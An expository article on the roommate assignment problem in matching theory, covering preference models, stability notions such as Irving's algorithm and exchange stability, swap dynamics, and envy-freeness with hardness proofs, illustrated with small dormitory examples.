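# Assigning People to Shared Rooms When They Care Who They Live With

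## The problem and how preferences are modelled

Roommate assignment is the problem of placing people in shared rooms. In the version treated here, each person cares about both the room and who else lives in it. The usual example is a university dormitory. The problem belongs to matching theory, the part of economics and computer science that studies how to pair people with each other, or with objects, according to their preferences.

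A housing officer has to assign 2n students to n double rooms. If the students rank only the rooms, the officer knows who wants the top floor, but not which two of them should live there together. If they rank only each other, and two pairs of friends both want the only room with a balcony, the officer cannot tell which pair wants it more. Even both rankings together are not enough. A student may rank Ben first among people and the corner room first among rooms. If Ben is assigned a different room, the officer needs to know whether the student would give up the corner room to live with him, and cannot tell this from two separate lists.

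Housing offices ask about both rooms and roommates. At Burton-Conner, a residence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rooming chairs assign first-year students to temporary rooms using a survey about quietness, roommates and single-gender or mixed housing, according to MIT's *Burton-Conner Action Plan* (2022). Huzhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Online Roommate Allocation Problem* (2017), mention public housing programmes whose application forms ask for preferences over rooms and roommates, and list conference accommodation as another use. Gan, Li and Li (2020), in *Fair Resource Sharing with Externalities*, imagine an administrator who hears complaints of both kinds. Some students want another building for its layout or location, and others want to live with people who share their subject, hobbies or politics.

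### Agents, rooms and values

The formal model starts with a set of agents, the people who need a place, and a set of rooms. Each room has a capacity, the number of agents it must hold. The capacities add up to the number of agents, so everyone gets a bed and no bed is left empty. Most of the literature deals with 2n agents and n rooms of capacity two. Huzhang and colleagues extend this to rooms with any fixed number of beds, and then to rooms of unequal size. An assignment puts each agent in one room. Even 20 students and 10 distinct double rooms allow about 2.4 quadrillion assignments, too many for the officer to check one by one.

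Real dormitories have empty beds, but these are easy to model. *Peer Effects and Stability in Matching Markets* (2011), a study of students and houses, fills each vacancy with an imaginary student who has no friends and no preferences. The assumption that nobody may stay out of the scheme is more restrictive. In many models of group formation, an agent who dislikes every group can go off alone, and that threat limits what the others can impose. Agents here don't have that option. Nicolò, Sen and Yadav (2019), in *Matching with Partners and Projects*, defend the restriction by arguing that universities often build dormitory rooms for sharing and that it would be unfair to let some students live alone while others share.

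Only the agents have preferences, not the rooms. For each room r, agent i has a room value v(i, r), which is what the room is worth to i regardless of who else lives there. For each other agent j, agent i also has a roommate value w(i, j), which is what sharing with j is worth to i. The papers call the roommate value happiness, compatibility or external value.

Researchers usually assume that all these numbers are zero or more, even though people do dislike some potential roommates. When every room has the same capacity and an agent's values add up, this assumption rules out almost no preferences. Adding 5 to all of one agent's roommate values raises that agent's utility by the same amount in every assignment, so no comparison between assignments changes, and a disliked person can have a value of 0 while everyone else has a higher one. The assumption matters more when rooms differ in size.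 An agent who values everyone at 1 gets 1 from roommates in a double room and 3 in a room for four, and so appears to prefer having more roommates.

Some variants don't use values for named individuals. In *Stable Roommate Problem with Diversity Preferences*, Boehmer and Elkind (2020) divide the agents into two types, such as juniors and seniors, and each agent cares only about the fraction of roommates who share their type. This suits an officer placing first-year students who have never met.

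### Combining the two values

An agent's utility is a single number for the whole placement, room and company together. Under additive utility, agent i in room r gets

u(i) = v(i, r) + the sum of w(i, j) over all of i's roommates j.

Under Leontief utility, an agent in a double room with roommate j gets only the smaller of the two numbers:

u(i) = min{ v(i, r), w(i, j) }.

The additive form is more common, and both Huzhang et al. and Gan et al. use it. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* (2024) covers both forms but focuses mainly on the Leontief form.

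Additive and Leontief utility can rank the same two offers in opposite ways. Suppose a student can have a poor room, worth 1, with a close friend worth 9, or a decent room, worth 4, with an acquaintance worth 4. Additive utility is the sum of the two values, so the student prefers the offer with the friend, by 10 to 8. Leontief utility is the smaller of the two values, so the student prefers the offer with the acquaintance, by 4 to 1. Which form is right depends on whether good company can make up for a bad room. It probably can if the room is just small. If the room is an hour from campus and the student has a lecture every morning at eight, perhaps no friend is good enough. The Leontief form fits that case, because raising the friend's value from 9 to 90 would leave the utility at 1.

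Both forms need room and roommate values to be on the same scale. If we multiply the student's room values by ten, to 10 and 40, and leave the roommate values alone, the additive figures become 19 and 44 and the Leontief figures become 9 and 4, so both choices flip. Asking students to mark rooms out of ten and, separately, people out of ten does not show how they would trade one against the other.

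Keeping the two values separate also assumes that a roommate is worth the same in every room. A smoker, for example, is surely worse company in a room where the window does not open. *Rent Division with Picky Roommates* (2024) allows for this by giving each combination of room and roommate its own value, but students then have to fill in a much longer form. With 100 double rooms and 200 students, each student provides 299 numbers if the values are separate (199 for people and 100 for rooms), but 19,900 if every combination has its own value.

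### Binary values, symmetric values and the friendship graph

Much of the theory works with simpler numbers. Values are binary when each one is either 0 or 1. Leng and Roy (2025), in *Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities*, point out that a form made up of yes-or-no questions is likely to produce binary values. Roommate values are symmetric when any two agents value each other equally, so that w(i, j) = w(j, i). Values can be symmetric without being binary, as when two agents value each other at 7, or binary without being symmetric, as when one student ticks the name of another who does not tick back.

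When roommate values are binary and symmetric, a friendship graph can represent all of them. It has a point for each agent and a line between any two agents who value each other at 1. An agent's additive utility is then the room value plus the number of friends in the room. Gan and colleagues use this graph in their dormitory model, in which all rooms have the same capacity and room values may be any non-negative numbers. The graph does not show how strong a friendship is or whether two people who are not friends are strangers or enemies.

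If room values are binary as well, the choice of utility function decides which placements count as equally good. Additive utility in a double room can be 0, 1 or 2, so a good room with a bad roommate ties with a bad room and a good roommate. Leontief utility is 1 when both are good and 0 otherwise. Nicolò and colleagues avoid numbers and distinguish all four combinations, but their model is more restrictive in other ways. It requires that a friend of a friend is a friend, which splits the graph into separate circles, and that friends largely agree about what they are choosing. One of two friends may be fussier, but the other must like everything the fussier one likes. That seems a lot to ask in an ordinary dormitory, but their main application is Italian primary schools, where about a third of classes have two teachers who work as a team, and where colleagues may well agree on which classes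 are hard.

### Exchanges, efficiency and truthful reports

Several of the fairness notions use a hypothetical swap in which agent i takes agent j's place. Agent i moves into j's room and joins j's roommates, while j moves into the place i has left. Under additive utility, i would then get the value of j's room plus the values of j's current roommates, but not the value of j, who has moved out. A student who wants to live with j therefore cannot do so by taking j's place and would have to take the place of one of j's roommates instead. If i and j already share a room, the swap changes nothing.

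An assignment is envy-free when no agent would gain by taking another's place, and exchange-stable when no two agents in different rooms would both gain by swapping places. In a blocking pair, by contrast, two agents would leave their roommates to live with each other. *Balanced and Fair Partitioning of Friends* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of exchange to tables at a banquet, where a guest compares the company at their own table with the company they would have after replacing someone at another.

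An assignment is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other assignment makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Leng and Roy give a simple example of an assignment that is not Pareto optimal. Agents a and b share room 1, but each values room 2 at 1 and room 1 at 0. Agents c and d share room 2, but each values room 1 at 1 and room 2 at 0. If the two pairs exchange rooms, everyone keeps the same roommate and gains 1.

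Total value, which the papers call social welfare, is the sum of all agents' utilities. An assignment that maximizes total value is always Pareto optimal, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum. However, a Pareto optimal assignment may have a total well below the maximum.

All of this assumes that the officer knows students' true values, but in practice the officer knows only what they report. A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns reported values into an assignment. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the other agents report. A student can misreport their values for rooms, people or both. Nicolò and colleagues limit this by treating friendships as common knowledge, on the ground that they are mutual, so agents in their model can lie only about which projects or rooms they like.

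### Older models as special cases

Three older models each leave out part of the problem. In house allocation, which Chen and Sönmez (2002) illustrate with dormitory rooms and public housing, each tenant gets at most one house and nobody shares. This is the present model with every capacity equal to one, so roommate values play no role. The stable roommates problem goes back to Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted in 2013), which asks how an even number of boys can divide into pairs. It has no rooms, which is equivalent to having identical double rooms. A hedonic game, in which agents care only about who is in their own group, also has no rooms and often allows groups of any size. The 2011 study of students and houses had already combined a taste for houses with a wish to live near friends, but its houses also have preferences. *Assignment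 and Pricing in Roommate Market* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2016) then combined rooms and roommates in the model that most later papers follow. It has 2n people, n double rooms, a value from each person for every room and every other person, and a rent for each room that its two occupants share. Leng and Roy keep the values and drop the rent, as do Gan and colleagues, whose journal version is *Your College Dorm and Dormmates* (2023).

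### A running example

Four agents, a, b, c and d, must share two double rooms. The rooms are identical, so we can set their values to 0, and an agent's additive utility is then the value they place on their roommate. (Leontief utility would give the same figures if everyone valued every room at 3 or more, but with room values of 0 it would give everyone 0.) Each row of the table shows how much one agent values each of the others as a roommate.

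| Agent | Roommate worth 3 | Roommate worth 2 | Roommate worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | d |
| b | c | a | d |
| c | a | b | d |
| d | c | a | b |

The numbers come from Leng and Roy. Agent a likes b best, b likes c best, c likes a best, and all three put d last. Gale and Shapley used this pattern much earlier to show that some groups cannot be paired without a blocking pair.

The notation ab|cd means that a lives with b and c lives with d. Only three pairings are possible, and it does not matter which pair gets which room because the rooms are identical.

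| Pairing | a | b | c | d | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a with b, c with d (ab\|cd) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| a with c, b with d (ac\|bd) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| a with d, b with c (ad\|bc) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All three pairings are Pareto optimal. Agent a gets their first choice only in ab|cd, so switching from it to another pairing would make a worse off. Likewise, switching from ad|bc would make b worse off, and switching from ac|bd would make c worse off. An officer who requires only Pareto optimality could therefore choose any of the three.

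The pairing with the greatest total value is ab|cd, with 9, but adding the utilities treats one point of c's as equal to one point of anybody else's. Suppose c had written 9, 6 and 3 instead of 3, 2 and 1. This would not change how c ranks the others, but the totals would become 11 for ab|cd, 13 for ac|bd and 12 for ad|bc. The pairing ac|bd, in which c lives with a, c's favourite, would move from last place to first. If the officer always chooses the greatest reported total, c therefore has a good reason to exaggerate.

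## Stability in two-person rooms

An officer who has chosen a pairing must also consider whether the students will keep to it. Suppose the officer in the running example announces ab|cd. Agent b lives with a but would rather live with c, and agent c lives with d but would rather live with b. Agents b and c are a blocking pair, and if nothing stops them, they will move in together and leave a and d to share the other room. This produces ad|bc, which also has a blocking pair.

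| Pairing | Blocking pair | Their gains | Pairing after they move in together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | b and c | b from 2 to 3, c from 1 to 2 | ad\|bc |
| ad\|bc | a and c | a from 1 to 2, c from 2 to 3 | ac\|bd |
| ac\|bd | a and b | a from 2 to 3, b from 1 to 2 | ab\|cd |

Each pairing has exactly one blocking pair, and after three moves the agents are back where they started.

Gale and Shapley call a pairing stable if it has no blocking pair. They prove that this pattern of preferences rules out a stable pairing. Whoever lives with d has their last choice and would rather live with either of the other two. One of those two ranks that person first, so they form a blocking pair, whatever d's preferences are. A stable pairing can fail to exist because anyone may live with anyone. If each pair must have one member from each of two separate groups, as in Gale and Shapley's marriage problem,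 a stable pairing always exists.

### Irving's algorithm

With four agents the officer can check all three pairings by hand, but 200 students can pair up in more than 10^186 ways. The computer scientist Donald Knuth asked for a fast way to find a stable pairing, if there is one, and suggested that the problem might be NP-complete. Proposed answers to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as the problem grows. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. *An Efficient Algorithm for the “Stable Roommates” Problem* (Irving, 1985) gave a fast algorithm for Knuth's problem. It requires strict rankings, meaning that no student ranks two others equally.

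In phase one, the agents propose to each other. Each agent works down their own list from the top and stops when someone holds their proposal. An agent who receives a proposal compares it with any they already hold, keeps the one they prefer and rejects the other. An agent whose proposal is rejected, even after being held, proposes to the next person on their list. In the running example, phase one takes six proposals.

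| Proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| a to b | b holds it |
| b to c | c holds it |
| c to a | a holds it |
| d to c | c prefers b and rejects d |
| d to a | a prefers c and rejects d |
| d to b | b prefers a and rejects d |

Agent d has now run out of names, so the algorithm stops and reports that no stable pairing exists.

This conclusion holds because, as Irving proves, if y rejects x during phase one, then x and y do not live together in any stable pairing. Suppose this were false, and let y's rejection of x be the earliest rejection between two agents who live together in some stable pairing. Agent y rejected x because of a better proposal from some agent z. In the stable pairing, z must have a roommate whom z prefers to y, because otherwise y and z would be a blocking pair. But z proposes in order of preference, so that roommate must have rejected z before z proposed to y. This is an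 earlier rejection between two agents who live together in a stable pairing, which is a contradiction. In the running example, all three others reject d, so d has no possible roommate in a stable pairing.

If everyone instead ends phase one holding a proposal, the agents shorten their lists. An agent who holds a proposal from x cannot do worse than x in a stable pairing, so the agent crosses off everyone ranked below x, and those people cross off the agent. In one of Irving's examples, with agents numbered 1 to 6, agents 1 and 6 have only each other left after phase one. From best to worst, the remaining lists are 3, 5, 4 for agent 2; 5, 2 for agent 3; 2, 5 for agent 4; and 4, 2, 3 for agent 5.

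Phase two shortens these lists using a ring of agents in which each agent's second remaining choice is the next agent's first. Agents 3 and 4 form such a ring because they have the same two names in opposite orders. Irving shows that in any stable pairing that uses only the remaining names, either everyone in the ring gets their first choice or no one does. For example, if 3 lives with 5, then 4 must live with 2, because 5 prefers 4 to 3 and 2 is the only person on 4's list whom 4 prefers to 5. Irving also shows that if a stable pairing gives everyone in the ring their first choice, another stable pairing gives them all their second.

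The algorithm can therefore make 5 reject 3 and make 2 reject 4 without ruling out the last stable pairing. Agent 3 then proposes to 2, and 4 proposes to 5. After the usual crossing off, every list has one name left, and the pairs are 1 with 6, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5.

Larger problems may require repeating this step many times. The process ends either when every list has one name, which gives a stable pairing, or when a list is empty, which proves that no stable pairing exists. Irving gives a six-person example that passes phase one but fails at this step. After phase one, agents 1, 2 and 3 have only each other left on their lists, as do agents 4, 5 and 6. Moving 1, 2 and 3 to their second choices empties all three of their lists.

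The running time grows with the square of the number of agents. This is as good as one could reasonably hope for, because the length of the rankings grows at the same rate. For example, 200 students who each rank all the others write down 39,800 names in total.

### Tan's stable partitions

An empty list at the end of a long calculation is not much of an explanation to give to students. Tan found a shorter proof that no stable pairing exists, which Glitzner and Manlove (2025), in *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem*, describe. It uses a structure called a stable partition, which arranges all the agents in rings. A ring may have only one or two members. The arrangement must meet two conditions:

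- Each agent prefers the next agent in the ring to the previous one, unless these are the same person.
- No two agents would both rather have each other than the agents who come before them in their rings.

When every ring has two members, the rings form an ordinary pairing. Each agent's roommate is then both the next and the previous agent in the ring, so the condition on pairs of agents just rules out blocking pairs.

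A stable partition always exists, whereas a stable pairing may not. A ring with an even number of members can be split into neighbouring pairs in two ways, both given in *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem* (2015). For example, a ring of 1, 2, 3 and 4 becomes either 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, or 2 with 3 and 4 with 1. Splitting a ring of three or five into pairs leaves one person unpaired. Tan proved that the odd rings are the same in every stable partition, and that a complete stable pairing exists only if no odd ring has three or more members.

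In the running example, a, b and c form a ring in that order, and d is alone. Agent a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. Each of the three prefers the previous agent in the ring to d. The officer can show this to the students as a complete proof, which anyone can check in a minute.

This is also the only way in which four agents with strict rankings can fail to have a stable pairing. The odd ring must have three members, with the fourth agent left outside. The outsider would accept anyone, so each member must rank the next agent in the ring first, the previous agent second, and the outsider last. There are four possible outsiders and two directions for the ring, which makes eight patterns. Each pattern fixes the rankings of three agents, who each have six possible rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of having no stable pairing is 8/216, or 1 in 27.

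A stable pairing becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. Glitzner and Manlove cite simulations by Pittel and Irving in which about 64% of random examples with 100 agents had a stable pairing, but only about 33% of those with 2,000 did. Chin and Michelen have since proved that, for even numbers of agents with random rankings, the probability approaches zero as the number of agents increases. When no stable pairing exists, the odd rings that prevent one usually involve few agents, about 30 out of 1,000 according to a figure implied by Mertens's estimate.

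Students don't rank each other at random, so these percentages may not carry over to a real dormitory. Glitzner and Manlove tried several other ways of generating preferences and still found that stable pairings were mostly rare but the odd rings were few and short. They see this as a reason to look for a pairing that is stable within the largest possible group. In ab|cd, for example, the only blocking pair includes c, so a, b and d have no blocking pair among themselves. Herings and Zhou (2026), in *Semi-stability in Roommate Problems*, instead allow people to live alone and define a weaker kind of stability that always exists, because it permits a minimal intervention by a policymaker or a group.

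### Why symmetric values always work

A ring like the one in the running example cannot occur if roommate values are symmetric. In such a ring, agent a values b more than c, b values c more than a, and c values a more than b. If ab is the value that a and b place on each other, and ac and bc are defined in the same way, then ab > ac, ac > bc and bc > ab, which is impossible.

A simple procedure also finds a stable pairing. It pairs the two agents who value each other most, removes them, and repeats with those who are left. The first two cannot do better with anyone else, so neither will join a blocking pair. The next two could do better only with one of the first two, who will not leave. The same argument applies to every later pair.

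When values are symmetric, ties do no harm, since the officer can choose any of the pairs tied for the highest value. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) reports that without symmetry, ties make it NP-complete to decide whether a stable pairing exists. Yes-or-no answers produce many ties, but a stable pairing is still easy to find. The officer can pair people who say yes to each other until no such pairs are left, and then pair the remaining people in any way. A blocking pair would have to be two of those remaining people who say yes to each other, and there are none.

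The survey also mentions a case in which symmetry arises naturally, where each agent is a point in space and prefers others who are closer. Distance is the same in both directions, so a stable pairing always exists. A housing form would produce such preferences if it placed students on scales for bedtime and tidiness and assumed that everyone wants a roommate like themselves. That assumption seems fair for bedtimes but is less obvious for tidiness, since untidy people may be happy to live with tidy ones.

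### A pair with nowhere to go

So far we have assumed that a discontented pair can leave and live together, but in a full dormitory they may have no room to go to. Alcalde (1995), in *Exchange-Proofness or Divorce-Proofness?*, therefore treats blocking pairs as the right test only when nobody has a place yet. Once people have rights to the places they occupy, he proposes a test that considers only swaps of places, which later papers call exchange stability. Vergote (2015), in *One-to-one matching problems with location restrictions*, studies the wider class of problems in which people may want to form a new partnership but lack a place for it.

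In the running example, b and c are a blocking pair in ab|cd because they would rather live with each other, but they cannot do so unless a or d gives up a bed. For b to move in with c, d must take b's place with a, but d already has their favourite roommate and will refuse. For c to move in with b, a must go and live with d, and a will refuse too.

Whether Alcalde's objection holds depends on how the dormitory works. If b and c could rent a flat in town, the officer should still worry about them. Where the objection does hold, blocking pairs still fairly describe who is unhappy, but we can no longer predict that their unhappiness will break up the assignment.

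### Two-person and four-person stability

Chan and colleagues carried this idea over to the model with both room and roommate values, in two versions. Suppose i lives in room r with i', and j lives in room s with j'. Under additive utility, i and j both gain by exchanging places if

w(i, j') + v(i, s) > w(i, i') + v(i, r)

and

w(j, i') + v(j, r) > w(j, j') + v(j, s).

An assignment is two-person stable if no two agents in different rooms would both be better off swapping places. When the rooms are identical, the room values cancel out of each agent's comparison, and two-person stability is the same as exchange stability.

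Two of the three pairings in the running example are two-person stable. In ab|cd, agents a and d have their favourite roommates, so only b and c might want to exchange. Agent c would gain by moving in with a, but b refuses because b would have to live with d. In ad|bc, b is content, so any exchange must involve c and either a or d. Exchanging with a would make c worse off, living with d, and exchanging with c would make d worse off, living with b.

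The pairing ac|bd fails because a and d both gain by exchanging places, which produces ab|cd. Agent a gets b and goes from 2 to 3, while d gets c and goes from 1 to 3. Agent b also gains, going from 1 to 2. But c, whose consent is not required, loses their favourite roommate and drops from 3 to 1.

Four-person stability gives the remaining roommates a veto. An exchange between i and j counts against an assignment only if all four people gain, so in addition to the two conditions above it requires

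w(i', j) > w(i', i) and w(j', i) > w(j', j).

Room values do not appear in these two conditions because i' and j' stay where they are. With c's veto, ac|bd becomes four-person stable, so all three pairings pass this test.

Which version of stability suits a dormitory depends on who must agree to an exchange. If two students can exchange rooms without asking anyone, an assignment needs to be two-person stable to last. If the housing office also requires their roommates' consent, four-person stability is closer to what is needed, but it counts an exchange only when every roommate strictly gains, and a roommate who is indifferent would probably agree too. Leng and Roy suggest, as future work, a version in which the roommates only have to be no worse off.

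### What exists and how hard it is to find

A four-person stable assignment always exists. Suppose we start from any assignment and repeatedly make exchanges that benefit all four people involved. Each exchange raises the total value, because nobody else's utility changes. No assignment can therefore recur, and since there are finitely many, the process must end. Chan and colleagues found a faster method in which agents choose in turn, with a running time that grows with the square of the number of agents.

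Four-person stability is easy to guarantee partly because it is a weak requirement. Leng and Roy describe a dormitory in which everyone values their present roommate at 1 and everyone else at 0, and their present room at 0 and every other room at 2. Each person gets 1 from the assignment. Any two people in different rooms could exchange places and get 2 each, but the roommates they left behind would each drop from 1 to 0. With 100 double rooms, all 19,800 pairs of people who don't share a room would like to exchange, and the assignment is still four-person stable.

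Two-person stability is much harder to get and sometimes impossible, as a small change to the running example shows. Let a, b and c keep their first choices but move d from last place to second, so that a ranks b, d, c; b ranks c, d, a; and c ranks a, d, b.

| Pairing | Who exchange places | Their gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | b and c | b from 1 to 2, c from 2 to 3 | ac\|bd |
| ac\|bd | a and b | a from 1 to 2, b from 2 to 3 | ad\|bc |
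| ad\|bc | a and c | a from 2 to 3, c from 1 to 2 | ab\|cd |

Every pairing now has an exchange that two agents want, whatever d's preferences are. But if d still likes c best, ab|cd is stable. Since a and d have their favourites, only b and c could block it, and c now prefers d to b. The altered example therefore has a stable pairing but no exchange-stable one, while the original has two exchange-stable pairings but no stable one. Neither kind of stability implies the other, so an officer who switches from one test to the other may have to reject pairings that passed the first.

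No efficient algorithm like Irving's is known for exchanges either. Chan and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-person stable assignment exists, even if every agent is indifferent between the rooms. *On (Coalitional) Exchange-Stable Matching* (Chen, Chmurovic and colleagues, 2021) credits Cechlárová and Manlove with showing that the problem is NP-complete even when each pair must take one member from each of two groups and all rankings are strict. If stability is defined by blocking pairs instead, this restricted version is the marriage problem, which always has a stable solution that is easy to find.

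Shortening the list of people each agent accepts does not help much. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, when each agent accepts only three others and everyone must get a partner. It becomes easy when each agent accepts only two. Their proof constructs preferences that represent a logical formula, using groups of 14 agents that can each be stably paired in only three ways. Finding a stable pairing then amounts to finding true and false values that satisfy the formula. They also show that the problem is NP-hard under the stronger requirement that no larger group can gain by passing places around in a ring.

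These worst-case results mean that no known method is both fast and certain to work for every dormitory. The officer may still find a two-person stable assignment for a particular dormitory.

### Reaching stability by repeated swaps

If students exchange places whenever they want to, the exchanges can go on forever, even when a stable assignment exists. Leng and Roy give an example with four agents, here called e, f, g and h, who share two identical rooms.

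| Agent | Roommate worth 10 | Roommate worth 6 | Roommate worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | h | g | f |
| f | e | h | g |
| g | f | e | h |
| h | g | f | e |

If the agents start in ef|gh, f and h have their favourite roommates, but e and g have their last choices. Agents e and g both get their favourites by exchanging places, which produces eh|fg. Now f and h have their last choices, so they exchange places and the pairing returns to ef|gh. No other exchange is possible in either pairing, so the agents alternate between the two. The third pairing, eg|fh, gives everyone 6 and is two-person stable, but the exchanges never lead to it.

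Sometimes the outcome depends on who moves first. In a six-person example by Chen and colleagues, one opening exchange produces a stable pairing immediately, while another leads to two pairings that alternate forever.

In the four-agent example, each agent's favourite likes that agent least, so every move that pleases one agent annoys another. Symmetric values rule this out. Leng and Roy prove that if roommate values are symmetric and all values are binary, the officer can start from any assignment, carry out any exchange that two agents both want, and repeat until the assignment is two-person stable.

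The swaps end because each one raises the total value by at least 2. Suppose a, who lives with b, exchanges places with c, who lives with d. Both a and c gain, and with values of 0 and 1 each must gain at least 1. Neither can have accepted a worse roommate, because that would cost 1 and a better room could bring back at most 1, leaving no gain. So a likes d at least as much as b, and c likes b at least as much as d. By symmetry, whatever a and c gain or lose in company, the roommates b and d gain or lose between them, so b and d together lose nothing. The total therefore rises by at least the 2 that a and c gain. (Leng and Roy's written proof concludes only that the total does not fall, which would not by itself rule out an endless series of swaps.)

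With n double rooms there are 2n agents, each with a utility of at most 2, so the total utility cannot exceed 4n. There can be at most 2n swaps. For 100 rooms, the officer makes at most 200 swaps and checks at most 19,800 pairs before each one.

The argument from total value fails if the values are symmetric but not binary. Leng and Roy give an example in which a and b value each other at 4, as do c and d. Agents a and d value each other at 2, as do b and c, and the other two pairs value each other at 1. Agents a and d value room 1 at 1 and room 2 at 4, while b and c value room 1 at 4 and room 2 at 1. If a and b start in room 1 and c and d in room 2, a and c each get 5, and b and d each get 8. Agents a and c then exchange places to get the rooms they prefer. Everyone then gets 6, so the total drops from 26 to 24.

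The swaps still have to end, though, and a different score shows why. Add up everyone's room value as before, but count the value of each pair of roommates once instead of twice. When a and c exchange places, this score changes by

[w(a, d) + w(c, b) − w(a, b) − w(c, d)] + [v(a, s) + v(c, r) − v(a, r) − v(c, s)],

where r is a's old room and s is c's. That is exactly a's gain plus c's gain, so it is always positive. In the example the score goes from 18 to 20. It rises with every swap, so no assignment can come back, and the process must stop at a two-person stable assignment. A two-person stable assignment therefore exists whenever roommate values are symmetric, whatever the room values are. What the binary case adds is speed, since with large or finely graded values the score may climb in very small steps.

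Even when the swaps end quickly, the result may not be very good. Leng and Roy give an example in which b and c are the only friends among four people, all room values are 0, and the starting assignment is ab|cd. For b and c to live together, one of them would have to swap places with the other's roommate, who would gain nothing and so has no reason to agree. The algorithm stops without making a swap, and b and c stay in separate rooms.

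## Envy-freeness in rooms with roommates

The assignment in that last example is two-person stable, but b would gain by taking d's place and living with c, and c would gain by taking a's place. Both b and c are therefore envious, because an agent can envy someone who would not gain by moving.

Gan and colleagues consider envy-freeness a better test of a dormitory assignment than stability. An assignment can be stable merely because the people in the best places refuse to leave them, and Gan and colleagues argue that it matters more for students to feel that the university treats them equally. However, envy-free assignments are much rarer than stable ones.

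### What the comparison includes

Suppose agent i lives in room r and agent j lives in room s. Under additive utility, i envies j if

v(i, s) + the sum of w(i, k) over j's roommates k

is greater than

v(i, r) + the sum of w(i, k) over i's roommates k.

As before, the value that i places on j does not count. McKay, Cseh and Manlove (2022) use the same comparison for identical rooms of three in *Envy-freeness in 3D hedonic games*. There, leaving out j can change whether i envies j. Say a student lives with one friend and one stranger, and another room holds two of the student's friends and a stranger. The student envies the stranger in that room, because taking the stranger's place would give the student two friends as roommates. The student does not envy either friend there, because taking a friend's place would still give the student only one.

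Every envy-free assignment, in which nobody envies anybody, is two-person stable, because two agents who both want to exchange places must envy each other.

### Favourite roommates and favourite rooms

If all the rooms are identical doubles, an assignment is envy-free only if everyone lives with a favourite roommate. Anyone who does not would gain by taking the place of whoever lives with their favourite. In the running example, a likes b best but b likes c best, so a and b cannot both have their favourites, and none of the three pairings is envy-free.

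| Pairing | Lives with a favourite | Who envies whom |
|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | a and d | b envies d; c envies a and b |
| ac\|bd | c | a envies d; b envies a and c; d envies a and c |
| ad\|bc | b | a envies b and c; c envies d; d envies b |

In the two pairings that are two-person stable, ab|cd and ad|bc, no two agents envy each other.

*Hedonic Seat Arrangement Problems* (Bodlaender, Hanaka and colleagues, 2020) gives a fast test for this condition. The officer draws a line between every two people who are each other's favourites, allowing for ties, and checks whether everyone can be paired along these lines. Few groups will pass. If ten students rank each other strictly and at random, the chance that they split into five pairs of mutual favourites is about 1 in 3.7 million.

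The test no longer works if some rooms are singles. A student whose favourite has a single room cannot live with the favourite by taking anyone's place, and so may be envy-free without living with them. Bodlaender and colleagues had argued that with strict rankings everyone must still live with a favourite. Ceylan, Chen and Roy corrected this in *Optimal Seat Arrangement* (2023) and proved that the problem is NP-hard when doubles and singles are mixed, even with strict rankings.

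Students can also envy each other because of the rooms alone. If every student prefers the same room and nobody cares who they live with, everyone outside that room envies everyone in it. Charging a higher rent for the room could make up for this, but Li and Li (2020) rule out payments in *Fair Resource Sharing and Dorm Assignment*, the first version of Gan and colleagues' work. They reason that schools must not discriminate between students and so cannot use money as compensation.

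Symmetric values do not guarantee an envy-free assignment either, although they do guarantee a two-person stable one. Massand and Simon (2019) also found this stability result in a similar model in *Graphical One-Sided Markets*. In an example by Gan and colleagues, four students share two identical double rooms. Three of them are friends with one another, and the fourth has no friends. One of the three friends must live with the fourth student and envies the two who share the other room.

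### Why existence is hard to decide

The officer can quickly find out whether an envy-free assignment exists when all rooms are identical doubles, but no fast method is known for larger rooms. Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even when there are only two rooms of equal capacity, both worth 0 to everyone, and all roommate values come from a friendship graph.

The proof starts from a standard NP-complete problem, the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group contains k people who are all friends with each other. The proof turns any case of this problem into a rooming problem that has an envy-free assignment exactly when the group contains k such people.

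For example, suppose we want to know whether a group of four students includes three who are all friends with each other. We give each student a companion. The student and companion value each other at 1, and the companion cares about nothing else. We add four fillers, who value room 1 at 1 and care about nothing else. These twelve people must share two rooms of six. A student with d friends among the other three students values room 1 at 5 − d, and no one values room 2.

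In an envy-free assignment, all four fillers live in room 1, because a filler in room 2 would envy everyone in room 1. Each companion lives with their own student, for a similar reason. Room 1 then has space for only one student and companion, so the other three students and their companions live in room 2.

A student in room 2 who is friends with f of the other two students there gets f + 1, counting the companion. If the student took a filler's place, they would get 5 − d from the room and d − f from friends in it, for a total of 5 − f. The student is free of envy only if f + 1 is at least 5 − f, so f must be 2. All three students in room 2 must therefore be friends with each other. Conversely, if three such students exist, putting them in room 2 with their companions leaves nobody envious.

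The same construction works for larger rooms of 2k people. So that no one values the rooms themselves, Gan and colleagues replace the fillers with a large set of mutual friends and add a second such set, too large to share a room with the first. They then represent each student's value for room 1 by the number of friends that student has in the first set.

Deciding whether an envy-free assignment exists is also hard with small rooms, which are more like a dormitory than two rooms that hold everybody. Bodlaender and colleagues show this for identical rooms of three and symmetric values. They start from the NP-complete problem of dividing a group into threes who are all friends, and add three newcomers who value each other at 2. Each newcomer and each original member value each other at 1. The newcomers must live together, since otherwise one of them would envy someone. Any original member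 with fewer than two friends in their room would then envy a newcomer, because living with the other two newcomers is worth 2. An envy-free assignment therefore exists only if the original group can be divided into threes who are all friends.

For rooms of three, McKay and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly finds an envy-free assignment, or determines that none exists, when friendships are mutual and nobody has more than two friends. The friendship graph then consists of separate chains and rings. If people may have three friends, deciding whether an envy-free assignment exists is NP-complete.

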